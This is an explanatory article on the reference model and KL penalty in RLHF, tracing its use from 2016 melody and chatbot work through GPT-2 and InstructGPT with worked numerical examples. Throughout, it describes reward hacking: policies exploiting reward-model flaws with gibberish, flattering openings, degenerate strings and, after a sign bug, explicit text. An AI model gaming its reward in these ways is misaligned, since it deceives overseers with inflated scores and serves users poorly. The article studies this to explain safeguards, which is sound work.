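# The reference model in RLHF: why it is the supervised fine-tuned model, and what distance from it costs

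## What the reference model is and how distance from it is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. It comes late in building a chat assistant, after the model has learned to write fluent text and follow simple instructions. During RLHF, developers usually keep a frozen copy of an earlier version of the model, called the reference model, and subtract a penalty from the reward based on how much the model being trained differs from it. In the classic recipe, the reference is a copy of the model from the start of reinforcement learning. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most RLHF implementations still used a penalty of this kind in 2026.

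### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Software draws one token using these probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws an end marker. Pretraining sets the probabilities by having the model predict the next token across a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. The pretrained model writes well but has not been trained specifically to answer questions, so it may follow a question with more questions.

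*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper behind the InstructGPT models, set the standard form for the stages after pretraining. OpenAI started with GPT-3, a pretrained model. About 40 contractors wrote example responses, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 further on about 13,000 prompts with such responses. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), still trains the model to predict the next token, but the text it predicts is now a good answer.

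The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues used these rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. The model is trained so that the difference between two responses' scores gives the log-odds that a person would prefer the higher-scoring one. A difference of 1.5, for instance, means that people are predicted to choose that response about 82% of the time. Only the differences are meaningful, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scale so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero.

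The last stage is reinforcement learning, which needs prompts but no further human labels. For each prompt, the model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO) in this period, adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. The model being trained is called the policy from here on, because it is treated as a rule that gives each possible response a probability.

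Four models take part in this last stage. In the InstructGPT recipe they all descend from supervised fine-tuned models:

| Model | What it does | Where it starts | Do its weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes responses | SFT model | Yes |
| Reference model | Supplies its own probabilities for the tokens the policy wrote | SFT model | No |
| Reward model | Scores complete responses | SFT model with a new output layer | No |
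| Value model, or critic | Predicts from a partial response how much reward is still to come | Reward model | Yes |

PPO uses the value model as a baseline to judge, at each token, whether a response turned out better or worse than expected. In *RPEG*, a system for running such training efficiently, Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) count six model runs in one PPO step. One run generates the response with the policy, three process it with the reward, reference and value models, and two update the policy and the value model. A popular newer algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), drops the value model and compares several responses to the same prompt with one another.

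In this loop, the reference model only assigns probabilities to text that the policy generates. The two models are identical at the first step, so any later difference between them comes from reinforcement learning.

### KL divergence and its direction

The standard measure of that difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a prompt x and a response y, write π(y | x) for the probability the policy gives the response and π_ref(y | x) for the probability the reference gives it. Then

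KL(policy ‖ reference) = average of [ log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) ], over responses y drawn from the policy.

With natural logarithms, KL divergence is measured in nats, and one nat is a factor of about 2.72 in probability. The divergence is zero when the two models agree completely and positive otherwise. The policy's drift is its KL divergence from the reference. Practitioners often say "KL distance", which Lambert calls a colloquialism, since KL divergence lacks the formal properties of a distance. In particular, it is not symmetric, so the order of the two models matters a good deal.

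Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. If the reference gives each a probability of 0.5 and the policy has moved to 0.99 and 0.01, the drift is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.5), or about 0.64 nats. If the reference instead gives them 0.99 and 0.01 and the policy has moved to an even split, the drift is 1.61 nats. In this example, making a rare response common produces two and a half times as much drift as almost giving up a common one. The drift in the first case can't exceed 0.69 nats, even if the policy abandons the response completely, but in the second case it grows without limit the rarer the response was under the reference.

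RLHF puts the policy first in the KL divergence, a direction Lambert calls the reverse KL. This penalizes a policy most when it often writes text that the reference would almost never write. It does much less to stop the policy from narrowing its range of answers.

### Measuring drift on a sampled response

Training software can only estimate the average in the definition, because the average runs over every string the policy could write, and that set is infinite (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025, *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*). The policy generates a response, and the reference model computes log-probabilities for the same tokens. The software then takes the difference between the two models' log-probabilities at each token and adds up the differences. This sum equals the difference in log-probability for the whole response, because a model's probability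 for a response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, and logarithms turn products into sums.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of France, and the policy, after some training on human preferences, writes "Great question! Paris."

| Token | Policy's probability | Reference's probability | Ratio | Log-ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.60 | 0.06 | 10.0 | 2.30 |
| question | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 0.18 |
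| ! | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| Paris | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.8 | −0.22 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| end marker | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.00 |

The log-ratios add up to 2.67 nats. This is the natural logarithm of 14.4, the product of the ratios, so the policy was 14.4 times as likely as the reference to write this response. Nearly all of the total comes from the first token, "Great". After that token, the reference would continue in much the same way as the policy.

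Dividing the total by the six tokens gives 0.44 nats per token. Either number may appear as "the KL" in a training log, and the gap between them grows with the length of the response. At the same rate, a 600-token response would total 267 nats.

Drift reported as a sum over tokens is hard to interpret without the length of the responses. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), which reproduced an early OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts, reports drift this way, and two of its runs reached about 50 and 85 nats. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the averages were at least 0.9 and 1.6 nats per token. These are large values, and both policies had begun writing strings of words with no spaces between them. Over an answer of 1,000 tokens, the same totals would mean that each token was typically only 5 to 9 per cent more probable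 under the policy than under the reference.

One response also gives a noisy estimate. If the policy had written just "Paris.", which it now does less often than the reference, the log-ratio would have been negative, although the true divergence never is. Averaging over many responses removes most of this noise. Amini and colleagues compared GPT-2, a small model, before and after training it to write positive film reviews, and measured a KL divergence of 6.76 across 512 prompts. The estimate had a standard deviation of 0.16 with one response per prompt and 0.05 with ten. They and others have proposed alternative estimators, some of them less noisy. The running estimate also helps detect problems, since a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model, as Lambert remarks in *Lecture 10*.

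### The price of a nat

With drift measured, the training objective is short. The policy should maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference),

where the reward is the reward model's score and β, the KL coefficient, is the price of one nat of drift in units of reward. An exact formula exists for the policy that does best under this objective, though training only approaches it.

Two hypothetical models have finished training. Model A has an average reward of 2.0 and is 10 nats from the reference. Model B has an average reward of 3.5 and is 80 nats from the reference.

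| | Reward | Drift (nats) | Objective at β = 0.02 | Objective at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.0 | 10 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Model B | 3.5 | 80 | 1.9 | −0.5 |

B scores slightly higher than A at the lower β, and A scores much higher at the higher β. B has 1.5 points more reward than A but is 70 nats farther from the reference model, so the two score equally when β is 1.5 / 70, or about 0.021. The choice of β alone decides which model counts as better. It adds no information about which one people would prefer, and B's reward of 3.5 is only a reward model's prediction.

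The effect of a given β also depends on the scale of the rewards and on how the drift is computed. If every reward score doubled, β would have to double too to have the same effect. If the responses ran to 100 tokens and the software penalized the average drift per token instead of the total, A's drift would be 0.1 and B's 0.8. B would then beat A by 3.46 to 1.995 at β = 0.05, and the β at which they tie would rise a hundredfold, to about 2.1. It is therefore risky to compare coefficients between papers. Huang and colleagues used 0.05 with the summed version. Lambert's lecture describes current practice as a small fixed β or, in many recipes for reasoning models, no KL term.

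PPO applies the penalty at each token. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives each token's reward as −β times its log-ratio, with the reward model's score added at the last token. In the Paris example at β = 0.05, the word "Great" receives a penalty of 0.115, the word "Paris" receives a reward of 0.011, and the penalty for the whole response is 0.13. If the flattering opening raises the reward model's score by more than it adds to the penalty, keeping it increases the total reward. GRPO subtracts the KL term from the overall objective instead of the token rewards, for the same purpose.

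### Clipping in PPO limits something else

PPO also restrains the policy through clipping, which is easy to mistake for the reference penalty because both compare the policy's probabilities with those of another version of the model. For clipping, that version is the rollout policy, which is the policy that generated the current batch of responses.

In each round of PPO, the policy writes a batch of responses, and the software records the probability the policy gave each token. The algorithm then makes several passes over the batch, and after each weight update it divides every token's new probability by the recorded one. If a response was better than expected, raising a token's probability improves the objective only until this ratio reaches 1 + ε. If the response was worse than expected, lowering the probability helps only until the ratio reaches 1 − ε. Huang and colleagues set ε to 0.2,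 so the range was 0.8 to 1.2. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, says this clipping "removes the incentive" to move the ratio outside that range. The updated policy then writes a new batch, and its probabilities become the new baseline.

The baseline therefore moves with the policy. Suppose a token starts with a probability of 1 per cent, which rises by a factor of 1.2 in each round, the largest increase allowed. After 20 rounds its probability is 38 per cent, although no round exceeded the limit. The reference penalty uses the ratio of this 38 per cent to the original 1 per cent, which gives a log-ratio of 3.6 nats for this token.

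Even within a round, clipping removes the incentive to move the policy further but does not prevent the movement. Since all tokens share the same weights, an update made for one token also shifts the probabilities of others. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) showed mathematically that bounding the probability ratio is not enough to bound the KL divergence. Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026), in *OR Else*, say that clipping in language model training puts no hard limit on the KL divergence or on cumulative drift. Clipping is meant to keep each round of updates from wrecking the policy, but a training run can still end very far from the reference model even if no single round does much damage.

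The two restraints can also conflict. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the policy must stay close to both its latest version and the supervised fine-tuned model, and that the region satisfying both requirements shrinks as training moves the policy away from its starting point.

### What drift may damage

Reinforcement learning is supposed to change the model, so a policy isn't worse just because it differs from its reference. The case for penalizing distance is that two kinds of harm may come with it. He and colleagues say the penalty serves to limit reward hacking (high scores for poor responses) and to preserve prior knowledge.

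In reward hacking, the policy's score keeps climbing while its responses get worse. A reward model is trained on people's comparisons of text, and for Ouyang and colleagues most of that text came from their supervised fine-tuned models. Near the reference, the policy writes similar text, so the score has some basis in those comparisons. Far from the reference, the reward model is extrapolating, and training the policy to raise the score tends to move it toward text that the reward model scores too highly. Preventing reward hacking was the only reason Ouyang and colleagues gave for their KL penalty.

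A model rewarded for polite answers can lose prior knowledge, such as its French, arithmetic and reading comprehension, because the weights that produce polite answers also hold these skills and the reward doesn't test them. The KL penalty protects them only indirectly, since it measures drift on the training prompts and the policy's responses to them. A skill that those prompts never require could decay without increasing the penalty much.

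Either harm can occur without the other. A policy rewarded by an exact check on its answers could forget a great deal while its score stayed accurate. A policy could also exploit a flaw in its reward model, such as overly high scores for flattering openings, and still translate French as well as before.

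## 2017 to 2019: the pretrained model as the first reference

The reference penalty is older than chat assistants. Researchers first used it on small networks that wrote melodies, with a reference network trained only to continue music. When OpenAI applied the method to GPT-2 in 2019, the reference was a model trained to predict text, with no examples of good responses to the task.

### Melodies, molecules and small talk

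Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, a paper presented at a conference in 2017, trained a small recurrent network to predict the next note in melodies from 30,000 songs. The network's own melodies wandered, and 63% of the notes belonged to an excessively repeated stretch. So they took some rules from a composition textbook, such as staying in key, and used reinforcement learning to reward melodies that followed them. A frozen copy of the original network supplied a probability for each note, and the policy had to maximise

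average reward / c − KL(policy ‖ original network).

Multiplying by c gives the RLHF objective, with c in place of β. The approach is called KL control, after a branch of control theory.

The rules described good music incompletely, so the policy had to learn melody mostly from the data. A comparison model trained only to follow the rules ended up choosing notes with an average log-probability of −3.65 under the original network, or a probability of about 1 in 38. There were 38 options at each step, and Jaques and colleagues called this essentially a random policy by the original network's standards. The penalized models stayed closer to the original network over three million training steps and almost eliminated repeated notes. Listeners preferred their melodies to the original network's but never heard the rules-only model, so the study doesn't show that the penalty itself improved the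 music.

The same paper trained a network to write molecules as strings of letters, with rewards for drug-like properties. The model could exploit these rewards by writing "N" repeatedly or a long chain of carbon atoms, "CCCCC", so the paper added penalties for such strings to the reward. The trained model still wrote simpler molecules with more carbon than the original network did, partly because carbon was already very probable under the original network. Its molecules also scored lower on one measure of drug-likeness, 0.42 against 0.68. A KL penalty gives little protection against a trick that is already common in the reference model's output.

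Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied the method to chatbots in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), with a pretrained dialogue model as the reference. The reward was based on signs of user enjoyment, such as cheerful replies, long conversations and laughter, plus a bonus for asking questions. Training used a fixed set of 14,232 exchanges, so the algorithm tended to overestimate the value of responses that the data hardly covered and couldn't try them out to correct the error.

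Without the penalty, the chatbot asked a question on every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, producing sentences like "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, it wrote plausible sentences and became more polite and cheerful. Users rated the chatbots on five seven-point scales. Out of a possible 35 points, the penalized chatbots averaged 14.0 to 14.7 and the others 10.6 to 11.9, so both groups scored low. Compared with the pretrained model, reinforcement learning improved users' measured reactions but not their quality ratings. A follow-up, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (2020), kept a pretrained model as the reference.

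### GPT-2 and three reasons for the penalty

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) combined the penalty with a reward model trained on human comparisons. They fine-tuned the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on four tasks. In two, the model continued a passage from a book, either in a positive tone or with vivid description. In the other two, it summarised either news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail or Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset.

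For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on BookCorpus, a collection of books, and used the result as both the starting point and the reference. They called this step supervised fine-tuning, but it only taught the model to write like a book. The training text included no continuations selected for being positive or descriptive, so the result was not an SFT model in the later sense. For summaries, the reference was GPT-2 itself, with "TL;DR:" added after the text as a cue. In every case they lowered the model's sampling temperature, which makes probable tokens more probable, and built this change into the reference. When Huang and colleagues left out this adjustment in an informal test, the KL rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

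Ziegler and colleagues gave three purposes for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, rewarding the policy for spreading probability over many responses. It keeps the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid. In the style tasks, it is also part of the task itself, because labellers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

The first purpose accounts for only part of the penalty, as a little algebra shows:

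−β × KL(policy ‖ reference) = β × (entropy of the policy) + β × (average log-probability of the policy's text under the reference).

Ziegler and colleagues tried training without the second term. The reward was a classifier's log-odds that a text was positive. With no penalty, the policy continued every passage they printed with the same string, which included "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" With an entropy bonus alone, the strings varied but were still gibberish. Both policies averaged a reward of about 8, meaning that the classifier gave their text a 99.97% chance of being positive. Keeping the text readable also required the reference's probabilities.

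Those probabilities do not distinguish good text from equally fluent bad text. In one run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced incoherent text, but the bug also affected the sign of the penalty, so training still pulled the policy toward natural language. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy learned to write only that kind of text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers did not notice until training had finished because they were asleep.

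Researchers could also serve the second purpose by collecting new comparisons as the policy changed, instead of keeping it close to the reference model. In some runs, Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times on labels that included the policy's latest output. This made no difference in the style tasks. In summarisation, labellers preferred the policy trained with fresh labels about 65% of the time, though the researchers warned that results varied a lot between runs.

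### The best policy under the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues stated the exact formula for the policy that maximises reward minus penalty, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, wrote out a derivation. Take a single prompt and write r(y) for the reward of response y. The objective is a sum over all possible responses:

objective = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ].

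Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm:

objective = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] ).

The expression in square brackets resembles a probability distribution, except that it does not add up to 1. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and divide by it:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting this into the objective gives

objective = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

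Z depends only on the reference, the reward and β, so the policy affects the objective only through its KL divergence from π*. This divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two are identical, so π* is the best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and notes that it was already known in research that treats control as a form of statistical inference.

In words, the best policy takes the reference's probability for each response, multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Lambert calls it the "reward-tilted reference". In this invented example, the third response is a meaningless string with a very high score:

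| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 | Best policy, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sentence | 90% | 0 | 77% | 55% | 1% |
| Cheerful sentence | 10% | 1 | 23% | 45% | 6% |
| Gibberish | 1 in a trillion | 8 | almost 0 | 0.0005% | 93% |
| Drift (nats) | | | 0.07 | 0.41 | 25 |

Making the gibberish nearly certain requires about 27.6 nats of drift, the natural logarithm of a trillion. The penalty for that drift is 13.8 points at β = 0.5, more than the 8 points of reward the gibberish adds, but only 6.9 points at β = 0.25. The best policy therefore changes abruptly between the two settings. The penalty discourages exploiting a flaw in the reward, but doesn't prevent it if the flaw is large enough.

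If two responses have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference. A response with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability, whatever its reward. The choice of reference therefore affects which policy training should produce, as well as how far the policy may move from the reference.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as a rule for updating beliefs, in which the reference is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior. They also explain that the unpenalized policy wrote the same string each time because, with reward alone, the optimum puts all probability on the highest-scoring response, or divides it among those that tie. A user who asks for a poem may not want the same one every time, even if it scores highest. This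 collapse would happen even with a perfect reward model, so it is a separate problem from reward hacking.

### How much reward the drift bought

Ziegler and colleagues trained a smaller GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, using the sentiment classifier as the reward, and measured how close it came to the best policy. Computing Z exactly requires scoring every possible continuation, so they estimated the best policy's reward by sampling many continuations from the reference and weighting each by exp(r/β).

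Policies trained with PPO earned more reward the farther they drifted from the pretrained model, but their text became less natural. The researchers plotted reward against drift but gave no score for naturalness, so the evidence for that decline comes from the samples. After two million training continuations, the policies still earned clearly less than the best policy would have at the same drift, though longer training closed most of the gap.

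At larger drifts, rewards kept rising, but the comparison required too many samples to be practical. A policy 10 nats from the reference typically generates text that is about 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the reference. Estimating the policy's reward from the reference's samples requires drawing enough samples to include many of these texts, which the reference rarely produces.

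### Adjusting β to reach a target

Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different drifts, which made them hard to compare. For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose the drift and let software adjust β. The targets were 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 nats for positive text. The continuations were 24 tokens long, so these come to about 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token. The rule was

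error = (measured KL − target) / target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2;

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error).

Suppose the target is 6 nats, β is 0.15 and the measured KL is 9 nats. The relative error is 0.5, which the limit reduces to 0.2, so β rises by 2% to 0.153. If the measured KL were 5.4 nats, the error would be −0.1 and β would fall by 1% to 0.1485. Because β can change by at most 2% per step, doubling it takes at least 35 steps. A training run had about 1,950 batches, enough for the controller to correct a poor initial value. Lambert traces the controller to a variant of PPO that doubled or halved its coefficient to keep the KL near a target.

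After the policy was trained on 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred its continuations to the reference's 88% of the time for positive text and 86% for descriptive text. But the controller can only hold drift at a target, and someone still has to decide how much drift is acceptable.

For summarisation, Ziegler and colleagues fixed β at 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit posts. They had scaled the reward model so that its scores for the reference model's samples had a standard deviation of 1. One standard deviation of extra reward therefore offset the penalty for 10 nats of drift on news articles and about 33 on Reddit posts.

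### Copying and the choice of starting model

In the summarisation experiments, Ziegler and colleagues started some reinforcement learning runs from pretrained GPT-2 and others from a version they had first fine-tuned on human-written summaries. Both kinds of run used 60,000 human labels. This comparison is relevant to the later move to a supervised reference.

| | Reddit, from pretrained | Reddit, from supervised | News, from pretrained | News, from supervised |
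|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences copied from the source | 71% | 6% | 98% | 30% |
| Labellers' choice between the two | 80% | 20% | 74% | 26% |
| Accurate summaries, out of 30 | 26 | 11 | 29 | 20 |
| Average ROUGE (overlap with human-written summaries) | 11.2 | 12.5 | 28.7 | 31.6 |

The policy that started from pretrained GPT-2 became what Ziegler and colleagues called a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences but skipped greetings and other preamble. The policy that started from the supervised model wrote summaries in its own words. These were closer to human-written summaries but much more often false, because they swapped names or merged sentences that did not belong together.

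The labellers' preference for the copier is hard to interpret. They also preferred its summaries to the human-written ones, for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but slightly preferred the first three sentences of the source to the copier's summaries. Their instructions penalized inaccuracy and did not mention copying. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. The accuracy counts, which the researchers made by reading the summaries themselves, are stronger evidence for the copier, although each covers only 30 summaries.

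The copying habit seems to have developed during reinforcement learning. Before it, the pretrained and supervised models opened a summary with the source's first three words about equally often (1.3% and 1.5% of the time on Reddit, 10.4% and 9.4% on news). Afterwards, the rates were 28% and 8% on Reddit, and 78% and 17% on news. The finding may also be fragile, since Huang and colleagues, in a 2023 replication, matched OpenAI's learning curves on the style tasks but found summarisation training brittle and had difficulty reproducing the smart copier.

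These runs don't isolate the reference's effect, because they also changed the model the policy started from. In the method Ziegler and colleagues describe, the starting model is also the reference and supplies the reward model's initial weights. The policies then wrote different summaries for labellers to compare, so the reward models were trained on different data. A test of the reference alone would have kept the starting model fixed and changed only the model used to measure drift. Ziegler and colleagues did not run that test, and OpenAI's next summarisation project, in 2020, used a supervised model as both the starting model and the reference.

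## 2020 to 2022: why the supervised fine-tuned model took its place

OpenAI used the supervised fine-tuned model as the reference in its 2020 summarisation project and again in InstructGPT two years later. Neither team argued at length for this choice. The supervised model was the starting point for reinforcement learning, and most of the reasons for preferring it as the reference come from how other parts of the method depend on it.

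### One supervised model, several jobs

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues returned to Reddit, where many users end a long post with their own short summary. These summaries served as demonstrations. The team kept 123,169 posts that had them and fine-tuned pretrained models on this data for a single pass. The supervised model then wrote the first summaries for people to compare, provided the initial weights of both the policy and the reward model, and served, frozen, as the reference. It was also the baseline that the finished policy was meant to improve on.

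Staying near a supervised model evidently left room for a large improvement on it. Raters preferred summaries from a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to those written by Reddit users 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. That policy ended 18 nats from its reference, and one with 6.7 billion parameters ended 14 nats away. Summaries had to be under 48 tokens, so these distances come to at least 0.38 and 0.29 nats per token.

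Ouyang and colleagues kept the design for InstructGPT and changed most of the details:

| | Reddit summaries (2020) | InstructGPT (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Reddit users' own summaries | Contractors' answers to about 13,000 prompts |
| Starting policy and reference | Supervised model, one pass over the data | Supervised model, two passes, with 10% pretraining text mixed in |
| Starting weights of the final reward model | Supervised model | GPT-3 fine-tuned on public language datasets |
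| Responses that people compared | Mostly from supervised models and Reddit users | Mostly from supervised models |
| β | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Responses written during reinforcement learning | 1 million | 256,000 |

The model called "SFT" in InstructGPT's published comparisons is separate from the reference model. The researchers trained it for 16 passes over the demonstrations and selected it for its high score from the reward model. When they report that people preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model, they mean this model, which was trained more heavily than the reference.

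The reward model also differs from the standard description, in which it starts from the SFT model. Ouyang and colleagues started the final one from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 that they had fine-tuned on public datasets such as reading comprehension tests, "mostly for historical reasons", and used it for policies of every size. A supervised model also influenced the prompts, most of which customers had typed into an earlier InstructGPT model trained only on demonstrations.

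Stiennon and colleagues gave two purposes for the KL penalty, both already known from work in 2019. It deters the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps the output close to what the reward model was trained on. Neither purpose requires a supervised reference. A pretrained one might serve as well, so each reason needs to be checked against that alternative.

### The text that raters compared

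If the penalty is meant to keep the policy's outputs close to the text the reward model was trained on, the natural reference is the model that generated that text.

According to the label breakdown that Stiennon and colleagues published, about 77% of the pairs used for their final reward model contained no summary from a reinforcement learning policy. Each summary in those pairs came from a Reddit user or a supervised model, and in some cases an earlier reward model had picked it as the best of 8 to 512 supervised samples.

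However, the reference model itself generated little of this text. OpenAI trained several generations of supervised models during the project, and ordinary samples from two early ones appear in 58% of the pairs. Ordinary samples from the final 1.3-billion-parameter reference appear in about 4%, and those from the 6.7-billion-parameter one in about 1%. All these models were trained on Reddit users' summaries, so their writing was probably similar. Still, the labels support a claim about supervised summaries in general more strongly than one about this particular reference.

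The remaining 23% of pairs include at least one summary by a policy. Most of these came from two policies, 9.4 and 19 nats from their supervised model. The final reward model was therefore trained on some text from policies about as far from the supervised model as the final policies were. This helps only to a limited extent, because two policies can be equally far from the reference and still write quite different text.

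On pairs of summaries written by policies, the reward model agreed with the raters 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the disagreement probably reflects how hard the comparison was. The researchers agreed with one another only about 65% of the time on two samples from the same policy, but about 80% of the time when comparing a supervised sample with a human summary. Stronger evidence that the reward model was unreliable away from the reference comes from policies pushed much farther from it, whose summaries got worse while their scores kept rising.

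The probability of a summary under the supervised model was an even worse guide to raters' preferences. On pairs of summaries written by policies, it agreed with raters half the time or less. The reward model can probably judge text that is likely under the reference, but such text isn't necessarily better.

Sharing initial weights seems to matter less than sharing text. Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models gave similar results whether they started from GPT-3 or from the SFT model. This is therefore a reason to choose as the reference whichever model wrote the responses being compared. In OpenAI's 2019 runs from pretrained GPT-2, GPT-2 itself wrote the first responses that people compared, so by this reasoning it was a sensible reference.

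### What a pretrained reference would pull towards

Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a definition of "serendipity" and asked it to use the word in a sentence. It wrote three more exercises of the same form, each with a new definition. This is a reasonable way to continue a web page, since a page with one vocabulary exercise often has several, but it is useless as an answer. A KL penalty measured from GPT-3 would penalize a policy for answering the question but not for adding exercises.

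Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses: a good answer, a rambling continuation, and text that exploits a flaw in the reward model. The reward model scores them 1, 0 and 4. At β = 0.5, the formula for the best policy multiplies the good answer's probability by 7.4, the rambling one's by 1 and the exploit's by 2,981 before rescaling.

| Response | Reward | SFT model | Best policy from the SFT reference | Pretrained model | Best policy from the pretrained reference |
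|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 90% | 94% | 5% | 23% |
| Rambling | 0 | 9.99% | 1% | 94.99% | 59% |
| Exploit | 4 | 0.01% | 4% | 0.01% | 18% |

With the pretrained reference, the policy still rambles most of the time, even after perfect training. Training multiplies the odds of the good answer against rambling by 7.4, but they started at 1 to 19. The exploit also ends up more likely than with the SFT reference, although both references gave it the same probability, because the good answer starts with so little. With the SFT reference, the good answer starts with 90% of the probability and keeps nearly all of it.

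With the pretrained reference, no value of β gives the good answer a probability above 23%. Raising β brings back more rambling, and lowering it shifts probability to the exploit before the good answer becomes likely. With the SFT reference, the good answer can reach 97%, at a β of about 0.69.

These numbers also illustrate why it helps for drift to start at zero. If training starts from the SFT model but measures drift from the pretrained one, the policy is 2.4 nats from its reference before the first update. At β = 0.5, the penalty for that distance is 1.19 points and the policy's average reward is 0.90, so its objective is −0.29. The unchanged pretrained model would have an objective of 0.05. Training would therefore improve the objective by undoing much of the supervised stage. When the SFT model is its own reference, the same policy starts with no penalty and an objective of 0.90, and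 any later penalty is for a change that reinforcement learning made.

At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the penalty for those 2.4 nats would be only 0.05 points, so the pull towards the pretrained model would be far weaker. The choice of reference matters less when β is smaller.

Nor does a good reference make up for a price that is too low. Here is the same example with the SFT reference at two values of β:

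| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward (the reward model's average score) | 1.11 | 3.84 |
| Drift from the SFT model (nats) | 0.27 | 8.5 |
| Good answer | 94% | 5% |
| Exploit | 4% | 95% |

Halving β more than triples the proxy reward, which would look like a great success to someone watching only the reward, but it almost eliminates the good answer. The penalty for moving 8.5 nats from the SFT model is about 2.1 points, and the exploit adds 2.9 points to that model's average score, so the policy still has a net gain.

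In real runs too, the policy's distance from the reference can depend sharply on β. Stiennon and colleagues trained three policies from the same supervised model against the same reward model. The policy ended 3.8 nats from the reference at a β of 0.10, 9.4 nats at 0.07, and 19 nats at 0.05.

### The reference as a prior

Korbak and colleagues treat the reference model as a prior and the reward as evidence. In the three-response example, the odds of the good answer over rambling are 9 to 1 under the SFT prior, and the evidence multiplies them by 7.4, to about 67 to 1. With the pretrained model as the prior, the same evidence leaves rambling 2.6 times as likely as the good answer.

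Under this reading, a pretrained model is a prior over what might come next on a page, while a model fine-tuned on contractors' answers is a prior over what a contractor might reply. The fine-tuned model is a closer starting point, so there is less to correct using evidence about which replies people prefer.

Korbak and colleagues use this view to separate defining the distribution the model ought to have, which means choosing the reference, the reward and β, from producing a model that matches it. PPO produces the model by variational inference, a standard way of approximating a distribution that is too complex to compute. Other methods need no training. If the only requirement is that a chatbot never swear, software can sample responses from the reference and discard any that contain a swear word. The remaining responses follow the posterior exactly.

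The separation helps diagnose failures. In the three-response example, the rambling policy is optimal for a badly chosen objective, and a better optimiser would reach it sooner. A policy could also miss a sensible target because training was too short or unstable.

Korbak and colleagues also argue that RLHF's success is mostly due to the KL term. Maximising reward without it leads to degenerate text, while methods that minimise a related divergence without reinforcement learning had given comparable results. They concede, however, that their view offers little guidance on settings such as β, and that it had not explained the regular relation between reward and drift that the AI company Anthropic had found in its own training runs.

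The coefficient β, which sets the penalty for drift from the reference model, fits awkwardly into the analogy with Bayesian updating because small values count the same evidence many times, and few statisticians would update a prior that way. The reward model's scores are on a log-odds scale, so exp(reward) can naturally be read as the weight of a preference. Dividing the reward by β raises that weight to the power 1/β, as if the same evidence had arrived 1/β times. That is twenty times at the β of 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used, and fifty times at InstructGPT's 0.02.

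### How much protection against collapse

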